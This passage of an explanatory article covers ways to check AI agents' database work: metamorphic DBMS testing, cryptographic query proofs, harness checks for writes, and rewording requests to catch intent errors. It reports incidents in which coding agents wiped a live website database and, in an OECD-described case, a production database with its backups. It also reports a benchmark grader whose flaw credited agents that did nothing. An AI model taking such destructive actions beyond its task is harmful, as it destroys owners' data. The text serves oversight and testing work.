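| Right outer join: also keeps unmatched rows from the second table | 1, 3, NULL |
| Values in both outer joins | 1, 3 |

The first and last lines must agree. But if the first table also contained a NULL, the left outer join would keep it, and both outer joins would then contain NULL. SQL's INTERSECT treats two NULLs as the same value, so the last line would become 1, 3, NULL, while the inner join would still give 1, 3. Lyu and colleagues require join columns without NULLs to avoid such false alarms. They reported 29 issues in four systems, and developers confirmed 27.

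Agents often build an answer in stages, and a database can hold an intermediate result in several ways. A view stores the query under a name, a common table expression defines the result within a single statement, and a temporary table stores the rows themselves. *Detecting DBMS Bugs by Constructing Equivalent Representations of Intermediate Query Results* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) runs the same query all three ways and compares the results. In one MariaDB bug, the temporary table correctly led to two rows containing 1, while the view led to one row containing 1 and the common table expression to one row containing NULL.

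Niu and colleagues found 54 new logic bugs this way. The best of four existing tools could detect 9 of them, but this comparison favours their method because it uses only bugs that method found. In separate 24-hour runs on each system, their method found 54 logic bugs and the best rival found 16.

The methods differ in which SQL features they can handle.

| Method | What it cannot handle |
|---|---|
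| Pivoted Query Synthesis | Window functions (calculations across neighbouring rows, such as running totals), correlated subqueries and some joins; aggregates such as sums only if the table has a single row |
| NoREC | DISTINCT (which removes duplicates), aggregates, window functions and subqueries |
| TLP | Subqueries and window functions |
| CODDTest | Expressions whose value changes from one run to the next |
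| EET | Supports all the features in Jiang and Su's comparison, including subqueries, joins, window functions and grouping |
| Join relations | Join columns that contain NULLs; queries without an inner join |
| View, common table expression and temporary table | Random and time-dependent functions; on some systems, a temporary table that the query uses twice |

Random functions cause trouble for nearly all of these methods. If a query picks ten customers at random, two correct runs will usually disagree.

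### Letting a language model propose relations

People have to invent each of these relations, and every relation misses some bugs. A particularly simple one is that subtracting a query's result from itself must leave nothing. A 2019 bug in TiDB broke this rule and went unnoticed for years because no tester had tried that relation.

*Automated Discovery of Test Oracles for Database Management Systems Using LLMs* (Mang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to propose the relations. Its system, Argus, starts with a query that contains placeholders, such as "any true-or-false expression on this table". The model then writes a second query that should always give the same result. Once Argus accepts the pair, it can fill the placeholders in thousands of ways, each of which gives a new test.

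A wrong pair would produce false alarms, so Argus checks each pair with SQLSolver, an equivalence prover, rather than relying on the model's judgement. Argus first replaces each placeholder with an imaginary column or table. It discards the pair if SQLSolver cannot prove that the two queries always return the same result.

The proof covers only the imaginary columns, and a real expression can behave differently. Suppose an outer join finds no match and fills the imaginary column with NULL. If the tester has replaced that column with `IFNULL(c1, 0)`, which turns an empty value into 0, the result may be 0 in one query and NULL in the other. Argus therefore applies three rules to whatever fills a placeholder:

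- It must not use random or otherwise changeable functions.
- An expression must give NULL if all its inputs are NULL, which excludes `IFNULL(c1, 0)`.
- An expression must give no rows on an empty table, which excludes `sum(c1)`.

Argus found 41 new bugs in five database systems, 36 of them logic bugs. One was in PostgreSQL, where a join that matched nothing returned 2 instead of NULL. TLP misses this bug because splitting the query into three parts does not change the wrong value.

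Mang and colleagues also tried replacing the prover with GPT-5 as a judge. They ran this version until it produced 20 bug reports, all of them false. One report came from a pair in which the first query had the condition TRUE and the second had `v.c >= v.c OR v.c < v.c`, which is unknown when `v.c` is null. GPT-5 was still usually right about the pairs it accepted, with only 1 wrong in a separate sample of 20.

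Even a small error rate is too high when real bugs are this rare. If 500 of 10,000 comparisons use a wrong pair, and one in ten of those gives different results, the tester gets 50 false alarms, against perhaps two or three real bugs. An overseer who let a language model decide which relations should hold would face the same problem.

Eight of ten pairs that the prover rejected were in fact equivalent. Argus can tolerate losing valid pairs because new ones cost little: generating a set cost about $3 in model calls, and turning the pairs into tests cost about $1 per thousand. Using more pairs also exposed more bugs. In six hours on an old version of the database Dolt, 5,000 pairs from Argus exposed 10 logic bugs, while 50 pairs exposed 2 and 11 human-designed relations exposed 3.

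### What if the database lies?

All these checks compare a database's answers with one another, so a dishonest server can pass them by answering consistently. Suppose the shop's server copies the customer table, leaving out the 800 people who never ordered, and answers every query from the copy. The partition check gives 3,000 + 6,200 + 0 = 9,200, and the server also reports 9,200 customers in total. Checking more relations would not help, because they hold for every possible table, including the false one.

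Even without any dishonesty, answers can agree with each other and still be wrong or incomplete. The server may answer from an outdated copy, or the agent's account may lack permission to see some rows.

To catch a server that hides rows, the overseer needs a fact from outside the server, such as a customer total from the accounts department or a few rows the overseer already knows. For example, the owner could add 50 invented customers before handing the table to the server, and tell only the overseer which ones they are. If the server hid 8% of rows at random, the chance that all 50 remained visible would be about 0.92⁵⁰, or 1.5%. If it hid only customers who had never ordered, the check would work only if at least one invented customer had never ordered. The method fails if the server can identify the invented rows.

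Verifiable SQL gives a much stronger guarantee because the server proves each result cryptographically. The owner's commitment is a short code that fixes the table's contents without revealing them. The overseer can check a proof against this code without seeing any rows. A server that left out the 800 customers could not produce a valid proof, because its copy of the table would not match the commitment.

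ZKSQL (2023) and PoneglyphDB (2025) use zero-knowledge proofs to show that a query was carried out as written, without revealing anything about the data beyond the result. ZKSQL's server exchanges messages with the verifier while it proves the result, whereas PoneglyphDB produces a proof that an auditor can check later without contacting the server.

Such a proof is valid only for the table the owner committed to, and that table could be false. The proof also doesn't show whether the query does what was intended, since the server could prove that the agent's faulty condition selects exactly 3,000 customers.

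The server does most of the extra work. It has to account for every row to prove that it left nothing out, including the 7,000 that the agent's condition does not select. It must also express each comparison, sort and join as a set of equations, so producing a proof takes far more computing than running the query. The owner needs a new commitment whenever the table changes. For a busy database with billions of rows, an overseer would probably have to reserve proofs for a few important queries and use the count checks, which take less computing, for the rest.

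## Checking that a write changed the right rows

Comparing SELECT queries tests how a database reads data, but an agent's UPDATE or DELETE can still go wrong. The database may pick different rows for the write than for the read, and even a correct write can cause changes elsewhere.

### Three commands with the same condition

A SELECT, an UPDATE and a DELETE with the same predicate should match the same rows. Song, Dou and colleagues turned this into a test for database systems, called DQE, in *Testing Database Systems via Differential Query Execution*. The three commands can disagree because database systems often have separate code for each. For instance, MySQL's developers told the researchers that SELECT and UPDATE go through different optimization steps.

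The tool fills a few small tables with random data and adds two columns to each. The column `rowId` gives every row a unique label, and the column `updated` starts at 0. The tool then writes a random predicate, puts it into all three commands, and works out which rows each command reached:

- The SELECT also fetches `rowId`, so its result lists the rows.
- The UPDATE also sets `updated` to 1, which marks every row it touches.
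- For the DELETE, the tool compares the `rowId` values before and after to see which have gone.

All three commands must start from the same data. In MySQL, MariaDB and TiDB the tool rolls back each write before trying the next, and in CockroachDB and SQLite it refills the table.

One TiDB bug could be triggered with a single-row table and a condition that was just an empty string (`WHERE ''`). SELECT treated the empty string as false and returned nothing, while UPDATE and DELETE treated it as true and changed or deleted the row. An agent that previewed its DELETE with a SELECT would have seen no matching rows, but the DELETE would still have removed the row.

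Song and colleagues reported 50 bugs, of which developers confirmed 41 and fixed 11. Of the confirmed bugs, 20 were in UPDATE or DELETE, and the 21 in SELECT mostly concerned wrong or repeated warnings. TiDB accounted for 37 of the 41, partly because it was tested most, as its developers replied quickly. MySQL's developers considered the behaviour in six of the seven reports they received to be intended.

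The tool ran about 1.78 billion sets of three commands and raised 122 alarms, including duplicates, or roughly one for every 15 million sets. An overseer who compares a single write with a SELECT will therefore rarely catch a fault in the database software. A mismatch is more likely to have another cause, such as another user changing the same rows.

DQE can handle joins, but not subqueries, grouping, DISTINCT, aggregates, window functions or random functions. It also misses any fault that affects all three commands in the same way.

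In the strict mode of MySQL, MariaDB and TiDB, a condition that only produces a warning in a SELECT should produce an error in an UPDATE. The SELECT may therefore return a row that the UPDATE correctly leaves unchanged, and a harness that compared only the rows would raise a false alarm.

### Several statements in one transaction

Many jobs take more than one statement. The shop's agent might mark customers as lapsed and then add them to a mailing list. A transaction groups such statements so that the database carries out all of them or none. COMMIT makes the changes permanent and ROLLBACK undoes them. The database also has to keep concurrent transactions from interfering with one another.

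In *Detecting Transactional Bugs in Database Engines via Graph-Based Oracle Construction*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023) used a tool called TxCheck to look for faults in how database engines handle transactions. In one MySQL bug, a table held the value 20, and one transaction changed it to 162. Before that transaction committed, a second transaction read the value and correctly saw 20. After the first transaction committed, the second should still have seen 20 under the isolation level in use, Repeatable Read.

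The second transaction then selected the rows in another table whose number was no higher than the stored value. Two of that table's rows held the numbers 8 and 53, and the query correctly returned only the row with 8. An UPDATE with the same condition, run immediately afterwards, changed both rows, as if the stored value were already 162. A harness that counted the matching rows just before the UPDATE would have found one, but the UPDATE changed two.

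TxCheck adds statements that record which rows each original statement reads or changes. It uses these records to work out which statements depend on others, then puts the original statements in an order that should give the same results without transactions. It runs them one at a time in that order and compares the results with those of the original run. If the dependencies form a loop, no such order exists, so TxCheck removes statements until the loop is gone.

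Jiang and colleagues used TxCheck to find 56 bugs in TiDB, MySQL and MariaDB, of which developers confirmed 52 and fixed 18. Unlike DQE, TxCheck supports subqueries and aggregates, and the MySQL example used both.

For an agent's job, an overseer could use a simpler version in which the harness runs the agent's statements one by one on a branch that nobody else is using, then checks that the real transaction changes the same rows. This works only if the branch and the real table hold the same data at the start.

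### A procedure for an agent's write

Together, these ideas can form a check on a single write. The table applies this check to the agent's original UPDATE, whose condition still leaves out the 800 customers who never ordered.

| Step | Result in the shop |
|---|---|
| Take a snapshot or branch that the agent cannot reach | 10,000 customers |
| Save the keys of the rows that the predicate selects | 3,000 keys |
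| Start a transaction and run the write | "UPDATE 3000" |
| Compare the keys of the changed rows with the saved keys | The same 3,000 |
| Compare checksums of all other rows before and after | 7,000 rows unchanged |
| Repeat the write | Nothing more changes |
| Commit if every test passed, otherwise roll back | Commit |

Every test passes, and the 800 customers still have the wrong status.

The snapshot has to be stored where the agent can't access it, because an agent with enough access can destroy the backups too. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes such a case at a rental management software company, where the outage lasted 30 hours.

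The harness should compare keys, such as customer numbers, as well as counts, because two sets of 3,000 customers can have different members. Counts can also differ when nothing is wrong. If a SELECT joins 3,000 customers to their orders and each customer has placed three, it returns 9,000 rows, while the matching UPDATE changes only 3,000. Song and colleagues avoid this problem by removing repeated row labels before comparing.

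The harness can find the changed rows by comparing the table with the snapshot, but this misses any row that the write set to the value it already had. On a branch, the harness can catch those rows by adding a marker column like `updated` or, in PostgreSQL, a RETURNING clause that lists the key of each row the UPDATE reaches.

For the other rows, the harness turns each row into a number with a hash function, which gives a different number, with very high probability, if any value in the row changes. It then adds the numbers:

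C = Σ h(row), over every row whose key is not on the saved list

If C is the same before and after the write, the other rows are almost certainly unchanged. With a good 64-bit hash, the chance that an accidental change leaves C the same is about 1 in 2⁶⁴. Because the hashes are added, the order in which the database returns the rows doesn't affect C.

Selecting the other rows by negating the agent's condition with NOT would be a mistake. As in the partition check, that returns only 6,200 customers, so damage to any of the 800 whose order date is NULL would go unnoticed. Using the list of saved keys avoids this problem, since a primary key is never NULL.

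The harness should also checksum the 3,000 changed rows, excluding the status column. Otherwise a write could mark the right customers as lapsed and erase their email addresses, and every test in the table would still pass.

Like NoREC, checksums require the database to read the whole table. Many databases keep a log of changes, and the harness can sometimes read the affected rows from that log instead.

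Repeating the write tests whether it is safe to send twice. A harness may resend a command after a lost connection without knowing whether the database had already carried it out. Marking a customer as lapsed twice has the same effect as marking them once. But if an agent cuts the price of every product over 100 by 10%, a product that cost 120 would cost 108 after one run and 97.20 after two. The agent may have done exactly what the manager asked, so a failure means only that the write should not be resent. The harness must undo the repeat before it commits anything, and it is safest to run this test only on a branch.

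PostgreSQL's row count can't show whether a repeated update changed anything, because it includes rows whose values stay the same. PostgreSQL would report "UPDATE 3000" again after the second run, so the harness has to compare the rows' contents.

### Correct writes that fail the check

A trigger is code that the database runs automatically when certain data changes. If the shop has a trigger that logs every change of status, the UPDATE also adds 3,000 rows to a log table. The checksum of that table will then change even though nothing has gone wrong. The owner can list the expected effects in advance, such as one new log row per changed customer, and the harness can check for them.

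Deletions can spread in a similar way. Suppose the manager asks the agent to delete the 3,000 customers, who have 9,000 orders in total, and the schema is set up so that deleting a customer also deletes their orders. PostgreSQL would report "DELETE 3000" after removing 12,000 rows. The harness would miss the 9,000 deleted orders if it checked only the customer table, so it also needs checksums for every table that depends on the customer table.

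Changes by other users can cause a false alarm. If one of the customers places a new order after the harness counts 3,000 rows but before the UPDATE runs, the UPDATE will correctly change only 2,999. In PostgreSQL, the harness can avoid this by running both commands in one transaction at the Repeatable Read level, so that they use the same snapshot. If another user has changed one of the rows in the meantime, PostgreSQL stops the UPDATE with an error, and the harness can start again.

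Other users can't change a branch while the harness checks a write on it, but the real table may change before the agent's write reaches it. The harness should at least compare the keys again on the real table. It should keep the transaction short, because anyone who wants to change one of the 3,000 rows has to wait until it ends.

A rollback cannot recall an email, so the harness should hold any emails the write triggers until after the commit, and the overseer should also check the email list.

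### A planning command that erased a live database

In July 2026 a developer let an agent running Claude Opus 5 repair the database schema of a personal website. The agent had access to the live database, hosted by Supabase, and could execute commands without asking. The AI Incident Database's *Prisma* page dates the accident to 28 July and lists three reports of it.

The agent was using Prisma, a tool that manages databases and changes to their schemas. Older versions of Prisma need a disposable "shadow database" to plan a schema change. Madden (2026) explains in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, a post on Prisma's blog, that the tool wipes this database without asking at the start of each run. It then replays the site's earlier schema changes there to work out what the real database should look like.

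The agent ran the planning command `prisma migrate diff` but gave the live database's address as that of the shadow database, so Prisma reset the live database. According to Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, the reset hit all 22 tables and removed users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. Prisma began to rebuild the schema from an outdated set of changes that did not include two of the tables, so those two disappeared completely.

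Within minutes the agent detected the damage and reported to the developer that the database was gone and that the agent was at fault. The developer recovered much of the content from backups and other sources but had to rebuild parts of the site.

Running the command on a branch and comparing checksums would have exposed the mistake before it reached the live data, because a planning command should change no rows and this one emptied the database. The trial is safe only if the agent has access to the branch alone, since an agent that also has the live address can make the same mistake during the trial. Counting rows beforehand would not have helped, since the command had no predicate, and neither would a transaction opened by the harness, because Prisma makes its own connection.

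Madden describes accidents like this as failures of the tools, while Antipov puts more emphasis on the agent's unrestricted access. Prisma is promoting its new version, Prisma 8, but the design does remove this particular risk. Prisma 8 has no shadow database, and it runs a test before and after each step of a schema change. When adding a column for phone numbers, for example, it confirms beforehand that the column is missing and afterwards that it exists. A test that looks only for the new column would miss damage elsewhere, so checksums are still useful.

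### Giving the same task to a second agent

An overseer who suspects an intent error can give the manager's request to a second agent, working on its own branch of the same snapshot. The second agent should not see the first agent's query. Once both have finished, the harness compares the final contents of the two databases.

Suppose the second agent remembers the customers with no order date and marks 3,800 people as lapsed.

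| Marked by the first agent | Marked by the second agent | Customers |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 3,000 |
| No | Yes | 800 |
| Yes | No | 0 |
| No | No | 6,200 |

This is the first check on the write that reveals the missing 800 without anyone asking about them. The harness can also look for what they have in common and report that none has an order date. The overseer can then ask the manager whether people who never bought anything should count as lapsed.

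The disagreement does not show which agent is right. If the manager meant to leave those customers out, the second agent made the mistake. Agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because both agents may overlook the same customers.

An advantage of comparing end states instead of the agents' SQL is that the results should match even if one agent uses a single UPDATE and the other updates the customers in batches. Some columns will differ anyway, such as the time of the last change or an automatically generated number, so the harness has to ignore them unless the task was about them.

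The end state also doesn't show intermediate changes. An agent that marked all 10,000 customers and then corrected 6,200 of them would finish with the same customer table as the second agent. But if each status change triggered an email, those 6,200 customers would have received emails that the second agent's changes would not have triggered.

### Testing the program that compares end states

Benchmarks often grade agents by the end state they produce. In τ-bench, agents serve simulated shop and airline customers by calling tools that change a database. The grader runs a reference solution and compares the resulting database with the one the agent left. It also checks that the agent's replies contain required text.

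Junjie Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, found that this grader overwrites the data it is supposed to check. To work out the correct end state, it resets the agent's database, runs the reference solution there, and never restores the agent's data. The first grade avoids this problem because the grader records a hash of the agent's database before the reset. But Chen's harness graded each run again after the session ended. By then the database held the result of the reference solution, so the grader compared that result with itself, and even an agent that changed nothing and said goodbye passed the database test.

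Chen corrected the grades by replaying each agent's recorded tool calls on a clean database. Of 4,320 runs, 4,194 originally passed the database test, and 2,883 passed after the correction. The overall success rate, which also depends on the text of the replies, fell from 94.3% to 65.5%.

| Agent | Original success rate | Corrected success rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 98.0% | 64.4% |
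| Qwen3.7-Plus | 97.7% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 95.9% | 71.9% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 85.6% | 52.5% |

The agent with the highest original score dropped to third after the correction, but its original lead was too small to mean much. The corrected scores of the top two are also too close to rank. τ-bench's own runner uses the first grade, so the error does not invalidate its scores. Others had already reported that the grader left the database altered, and Chen measured how this affected the results of a harness that read the database later.

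The agent's log can also be wrong. Chen cites an earlier report on a public archive of airline runs, in which 1,523 of 2,334 records ended with actions from the reference solution. In 58 records, the log contained the complete reference sequence although the agent had made no tool calls. An overseer who graded those logs would have credited the agents with the grader's actions.

To find faults like these, Chen tests the grader with five invariants, which must hold for any task, and three controls with known answers.

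| Type | What must hold |
|---|---|
| Invariant | Grading leaves the agent's end state unchanged |
| Invariant | Grading twice gives the same verdict and leaves the same state |
| Invariant | The order in which runs are graded does not affect the verdict |
| Invariant | If the grader fails partway, it restores the data and reports the error |
| Invariant | After the session ends, the agent's data is still there and the log has no extra actions |
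| Control | An agent that does nothing, or only says the right words, fails |
| Control | The reference solution passes |
| Control | An accepted alternative spelling passes |

Chen planted 21 faults in each of three graders: the shop and airline versions from τ-bench, and one written for the study. In 57 of the 63 combinations, separate tests confirmed that the fault changed the grader's behaviour. The eight checks caught 54 of those. All three misses involved the same fault, in which the grader suppressed its own error, so the check for failures recorded that there was no failure to examine.

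Comparing the database before and after grading was useful, but grading each run twice and comparing only the verdicts caught none of the 57 planted faults. The checks also missed that a grader looking for "343" in a reply would accept "1343". They caught 54 of the 57 planted faults, but that is not an estimate of how many unknown faults they would find, because Chen designed all the planted faults and two of the graders share the same code.

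The same mistake could happen in the shop if the harness loaded the second agent's result into the first agent's branch to compare them. Anyone who read that branch later would find 3,800 marked customers in both places and conclude that the agents had agreed. The harness should give every run a fresh copy, save a checksum as soon as the agent stops, and do any comparison on separate copies.

It should also test the comparison by running it on an untouched branch, where nobody is lapsed, and the second agent's result. The comparison must report 3,800 differences. If it reports none, its verdicts on the agents cannot be trusted.

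Chen mentions that τ²-bench, a newer version of the benchmark, replays both the agent's actions and the reference solution in fresh environments. A replay may not match the original run, because some tools return different results at different times. A tool may also save a change and then report an error, which makes it unclear what the replay should count as the agent's work. In Chen's data, all 33,402 tool results matched the originals exactly, but an overseer who replays an agent's work should check that the results match before trusting the end state.

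## Rewording the request and comparing the agent's answers

To look for intent errors, the harness can change the request in a way that should change the answer predictably, give the new request to the same agent, and compare the two answers. This is metamorphic testing, with the agent as the program and the request as its input. A check that starts from the finished query cannot detect an intent error, and a second agent that reads the same wording may overlook the same customers as the first.

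The follow-up should be a question, even if the original request was a write. The shop's harness would ask which customers have not ordered since 1 January 2025, instead of having the agent mark them repeatedly. It should ask for customer numbers every time, because lists with different columns are hard to compare, and start a new session for each question so that the agent can't copy its earlier query.

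### Four relations between requests

Let A be the set of customers that the agent's original query selects, and B the set it selects for the reworded request. Depending on the rewording, B should equal A, be contained in A, contain A, or be the complement of A (every customer outside A). In the last case, the sizes of A and B must add up to 10,000. The table assumes that the agent compares last_order with a date each time.

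| Reworded request | B should be | Customers in B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has placed no order since 1 January 2025? | Equal to A | 3,000 | Pass |
| Who has not ordered since 1 January 2024? | Contained in A | 1,900 | Pass |
| Who has not ordered since 1 January 2026? | Large enough to contain A | 5,600 | Pass |
| Who has ordered since 1 January 2025? | Everyone outside A | 6,200 | Fail: 6,200 + 3,000 = 9,200 |

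The first three relations pass because the agent leaves out the same 800 people each time. The complement exposes the error because it counts people who have ordered since 2025, so the query correctly leaves out those with empty dates, who never ordered. The 6,200 is therefore correct, and the missing 800 must belong in the original answer.

Small changes in wording could spoil this test. If the harness asked who should *not* be marked as lapsed, the agent might select the 7,000 customers its original condition did not select. Together with the original 3,000, they would add up to 10,000 even if that condition were wrong.

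The complement relation also assumes that every customer belongs to one of the two groups. If the manager meant to leave out people who never bought anything, the correct total is 9,200, and the failed check would be a false alarm.

As with writes, the harness should compare the customer numbers themselves, not only the counts. Suppose the agent includes the 800 customers with empty dates only when it answers the question about 2024. It returns 1,900 + 800 = 2,700 customers, which is fewer than 3,000, so the count check passes. But those 800 are not among the original 3,000, so the second set is not contained in the first.

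The equal relation might also catch the error, with some luck. The words "placed no order" could lead the agent to search the orders table instead of comparing dates, and a query for customers with no matching order would return 3,800.

### Compare the results, not the SQL

The approach goes back to *MT-TEQL* (Ma and Wang, 2020), which applied metamorphic testing to text-to-SQL, the task of translating everyday language into SQL. Each of its twelve relations changes the input in a way that should leave the model's query the same. Four change the wording of a question, for example by adding "tell me" at the start or replacing "minimum" with "lowest". The other eight change the schema, for example by shuffling its columns.

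Ma and Wang generated 62,430 tests from 1,034 questions in Spider, a widely used text-to-SQL benchmark. The five models they tested produced inconsistent queries in 1.9% to 4.0% of cases. The rate averaged 23% for synonym substitutions, but some of those were ambiguous. For example, "the amount of" could replace "the sum of", but it can also mean a count.

An overseer could not use all twelve relations. Ma and Wang remove or rename a column only after checking that the correct query does not use it, and the overseer does not have that query.

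Ma and Wang compared the queries themselves, which is less suitable for a model that can write the same request as many different queries. *SQLStructEval* (2026) tested newer models on paraphrased questions and had people check that each paraphrase kept the original meaning. It found that GPT-5-mini produced an average of 13.2 different query structures per question across the paraphrases, and Gemini-3-Pro produced 1.5. Different queries can return the same rows, so the harness should run them and compare the results.

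### Wrong columns and wrong logic

An agent may choose the wrong tables or columns, or it may choose the right ones and combine them badly. *Hallucination Detection for LLM-based Text-to-SQL Generation via Two-Stage Metamorphic Testing* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents SQLHD, a tool that tests for these mistakes separately.

The model first lists the tables and columns it would use, and eight relations test that list. For example, replacing the main noun in the question with a synonym should leave the list unchanged, while replacing it with an unrelated noun should change the list. The model then writes the query, and nine more relations test its logic. For instance, changing "greater than" to "not less than" can add rows to the result but not remove them. A single failure at either stage raises an alarm.

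One example question asked for the age and main subject of every student who does not own a cat. The model's query returned 35 rows when the question began with "Show me", but without those two words the model wrote a different query that gave an error or no result.

The shop's agent would probably pass SQLHD because it chose the right table and column, and none of the nine logic relations involves requesting a complement.

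Yang and colleagues tested SQLHD on questions from Spider and from BIRD, which has messier data. They report three measures:

- Precision is the share of alarms that are correct. It ranged from 55% to 72%.
- Recall is the share of wrong queries that raise an alarm. It ranged from 82% to 98%.
- F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It ranged from 69% to 83%.

These definitions assume that SQLHD's "positive" cases are the wrong queries. The paper defines them as the correct ones, but its results don't fit that definition. With the model GLM-4 on one set of Spider questions, accuracy was 95.6%, precision 62.5% and recall 94.6%. Those figures imply that about 7% of cases were positive. Under the paper's definition, GLM-4 would have got the other 93% wrong, which is unlikely.

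SQLHD's scores may not show what a harness could do alone, because its procedure includes a manual inspection of discrepancies. Yang and colleagues write that SQLHD outperforms models that evaluate their own answers, but they give no figures for the comparison.

Some of the relations look doubtful as well. The paper uses the change from "greater than" to "exceeds" as an example both of a rewording that leaves the result unchanged and of one that makes it smaller. Another relation removes a condition from the question and expects the list of columns to stay the same. If the shop's harness removed "who have not ordered since 1 January 2025", a correct agent would leave out the last_order column, which it no longer needs, and fail the test.

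### Choosing a rewording for the likely mistake

A general paraphrase may leave the difficult part of a request untouched. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating LLM-Generated SQL Queries through Metamorphic Prompting*, therefore choose rewordings to suit the mistake an agent is likely to have made. They built their detector, MRSQLGen, after sorting thousands of wrong queries by type of error. It works as follows:

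1. It replaces details in the request and query, such as names and numbers, with placeholders, and finds the ten most similar past cases.
2. It scores each type of error by how often it occurs in those cases, giving more weight to closer matches, and keeps the types that score at least 0.75.
3. It selects suitable rules from a set of 26, and a language model uses them to reword the request.
4. The model under test writes a query for each rewording, and MRSQLGen runs these queries on the same database as the original.
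5. It raises an alarm if more than 80% of the expected relations fail.

Besides paraphrasing a request, some rules change a date, reverse a comparison, break the request into steps, or spell out a limit or sort order. Others add a warning about a particular mistake and an instruction to check for it. Depending on the rule, the reworded request should return the same set of results as the original, a smaller set or a larger one.

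In Lin and colleagues' main example, a user asks for customers who placed orders in 2024. The model writes `order_date = '2024'`, which matches no full date, so the result is empty. Asking about May 2024 returns two customers, who should also have been in the original result. Telling the model to work step by step returns four customers, though that instruction should not have changed the result. Asking about 2023 to 2024 also returns four, but this check doesn't reveal the error because it only requires the new result to include everyone in the original, which was empty.

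The table compares MRSQLGen with other detectors on queries written by GPT-4o. The last two rows show simpler versions of MRSQLGen. One replaces its targeted rewordings with ten plain paraphrases, and the other raises an alarm as soon as any relation fails.

| Detector | Spider precision | Spider recall | Spider F1 | BIRD precision | BIRD recall | BIRD F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRSQLGen | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
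| GPT-5.1 as judge | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4o judging its own query | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.67 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Ten plain paraphrases | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Alarm on any failure | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.63 |

SelfCheckGPT samples several answers to the same question and checks whether they differ. It works poorly here because a model often writes nearly the same query each time, with the same mistake. Plain paraphrases of the question work much better, and targeted rewordings improve recall further on both benchmarks.

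The comparison with GPT-5.1 is uneven because MRSQLGen could run queries, while the judge saw only the request and the SQL. A judge that also saw the results might have done better. All the scores treat the benchmarks' reference queries as correct, but some are wrong.

MRSQLGen used an average of 7,925 tokens (the chunks of text a model processes) and 54 seconds per question on Spider, and 13,489 tokens and 73 seconds on BIRD. GPT-4o took 41 seconds on Spider and 62 seconds on BIRD to judge its own queries, so the extra wait was modest. SQLHD makes about twelve model calls per question, which cost a few cents and take under three seconds. Yang and colleagues halved the number of calls by stopping early when the first few relations passed, and lost less than 2% of F1.

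Those times come from benchmark databases. On a table with billions of rows, running ten extra queries could take far longer than writing them. If the overseer receives noisy counts instead of a verdict, each count also uses up some of the privacy allowance.

### How many failures should raise an alarm?

An alarm on any failure gives every relation a chance to be wrong. Suppose a correct query fails each of ten relations 5% of the time, perhaps because the agent mishandles a rewording, and the failures are independent. The chance of at least one failure is then

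1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

so the harness would raise a false alarm for 40% of correct queries. Under MRSQLGen's rule, at least nine of the ten relations would have to fail, which would practically never happen.

MRSQLGen's rule can be written as

number of failed relations > ρ × n

where n is the number of relations and ρ is 0.8. The reason for voting is that the original answer takes part in every comparison. A mistake in one follow-up breaks one relation, while a mistake in the original can break many at once. Lin and colleagues settled on 80% because it gave the best balance in their experiments, and other agents or databases may need a different value.

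On BIRD, the vote cut false alarms by about two thirds but caught fewer wrong queries. Suppose 400 of 1,000 queries are wrong. At the precision and recall Lin and colleagues measured there, MRSQLGen with the vote would catch 277 of them and raise 121 false alarms. Raising an alarm on any failure would catch 349 but raise about 362 false alarms.

On Spider the threshold made little difference. Even when any failure raised an alarm, recall was only 0.57, so 43% of the wrong queries passed every relation. Catching those queries requires different relations, because lowering the threshold can't do it.

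A high threshold would also miss the error in the shop. Only the complement relation fails, so the failure rate is one in four, below the 80% threshold. A simple majority would miss it too, because the agent repeats its mistake in the follow-ups for the other three relations, and those checks pass. Voting works best when the mistake occurs only in the answer to the original request.

This is a reason not to count all relations equally. The complement of a simple date condition has a precise meaning, so a gap of 800 customers is unlikely to come from the wording. If the answer changes when a vague request is paraphrased, that is much weaker evidence of an error.

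### When the rewording changes the meaning

The main objection to this whole approach is that a reworded request may ask for something else. Consider these two versions of the manager's request:

- Customers who have not ordered since 1 January 2025
- Customers whose last order was before 1 January 2025

The second request excludes customers who never ordered, because they have no last order, though most people would accept it as a paraphrase of the first. An agent that handled both requests correctly would return 3,800 customers for the first and 3,000 for the second, and fail the equal relation, which requires the two answers to match. The shop's faulty agent would return 3,000 both times and pass.

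*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) gives some idea of how common such problems are. It covers tasks such as answering questions and judging the sentiment of a text, and about 38% of the failures that people read by hand were false alarms. The detailed results put the hand-read sample at 967, although the introduction gives 937.

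False alarms most often came from changes that altered the input too much or too little. For example, one relation adds a spelling mistake and expects the same answer, but it changed "capital" in "What is the capital of Chile?" to "apitpul", which a model could reasonably fail to understand.

Other false alarms occurred because the software that compared the answers did not always recognise when two phrases meant the same thing. A harness that compares customer numbers avoids most of that problem, so the 38% figure may be too high for database work.

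Repeating a failed test does not show whether a bad rewording caused the failure. Cho and colleagues ran each of 99,099 failed tests nine more times. All ten runs failed for 46% of the false alarms caused by a bad rewording, compared with 21% of the real faults. A repeated failure may therefore mean only that the original and reworded requests differ in meaning.

A failed relation also doesn't show which answer is wrong. Cho and colleagues used tasks with known answers, so they could compare the failures with the truth:

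| | Original answer correct | Original answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Relation holds | about 53% of tests | about 27% |
| Relation fails | about 11% | about 10% |

In roughly half the failures, the original answer was correct, though many of these failures came from a real fault in the follow-up answer. An overseer deciding whether to accept the original query would therefore get more unhelpful alarms than the 38% suggests. The relations also detected only about 10 of every 37 wrong answers, because a model that gets the original wrong often gets the follow-up wrong in a similar way.

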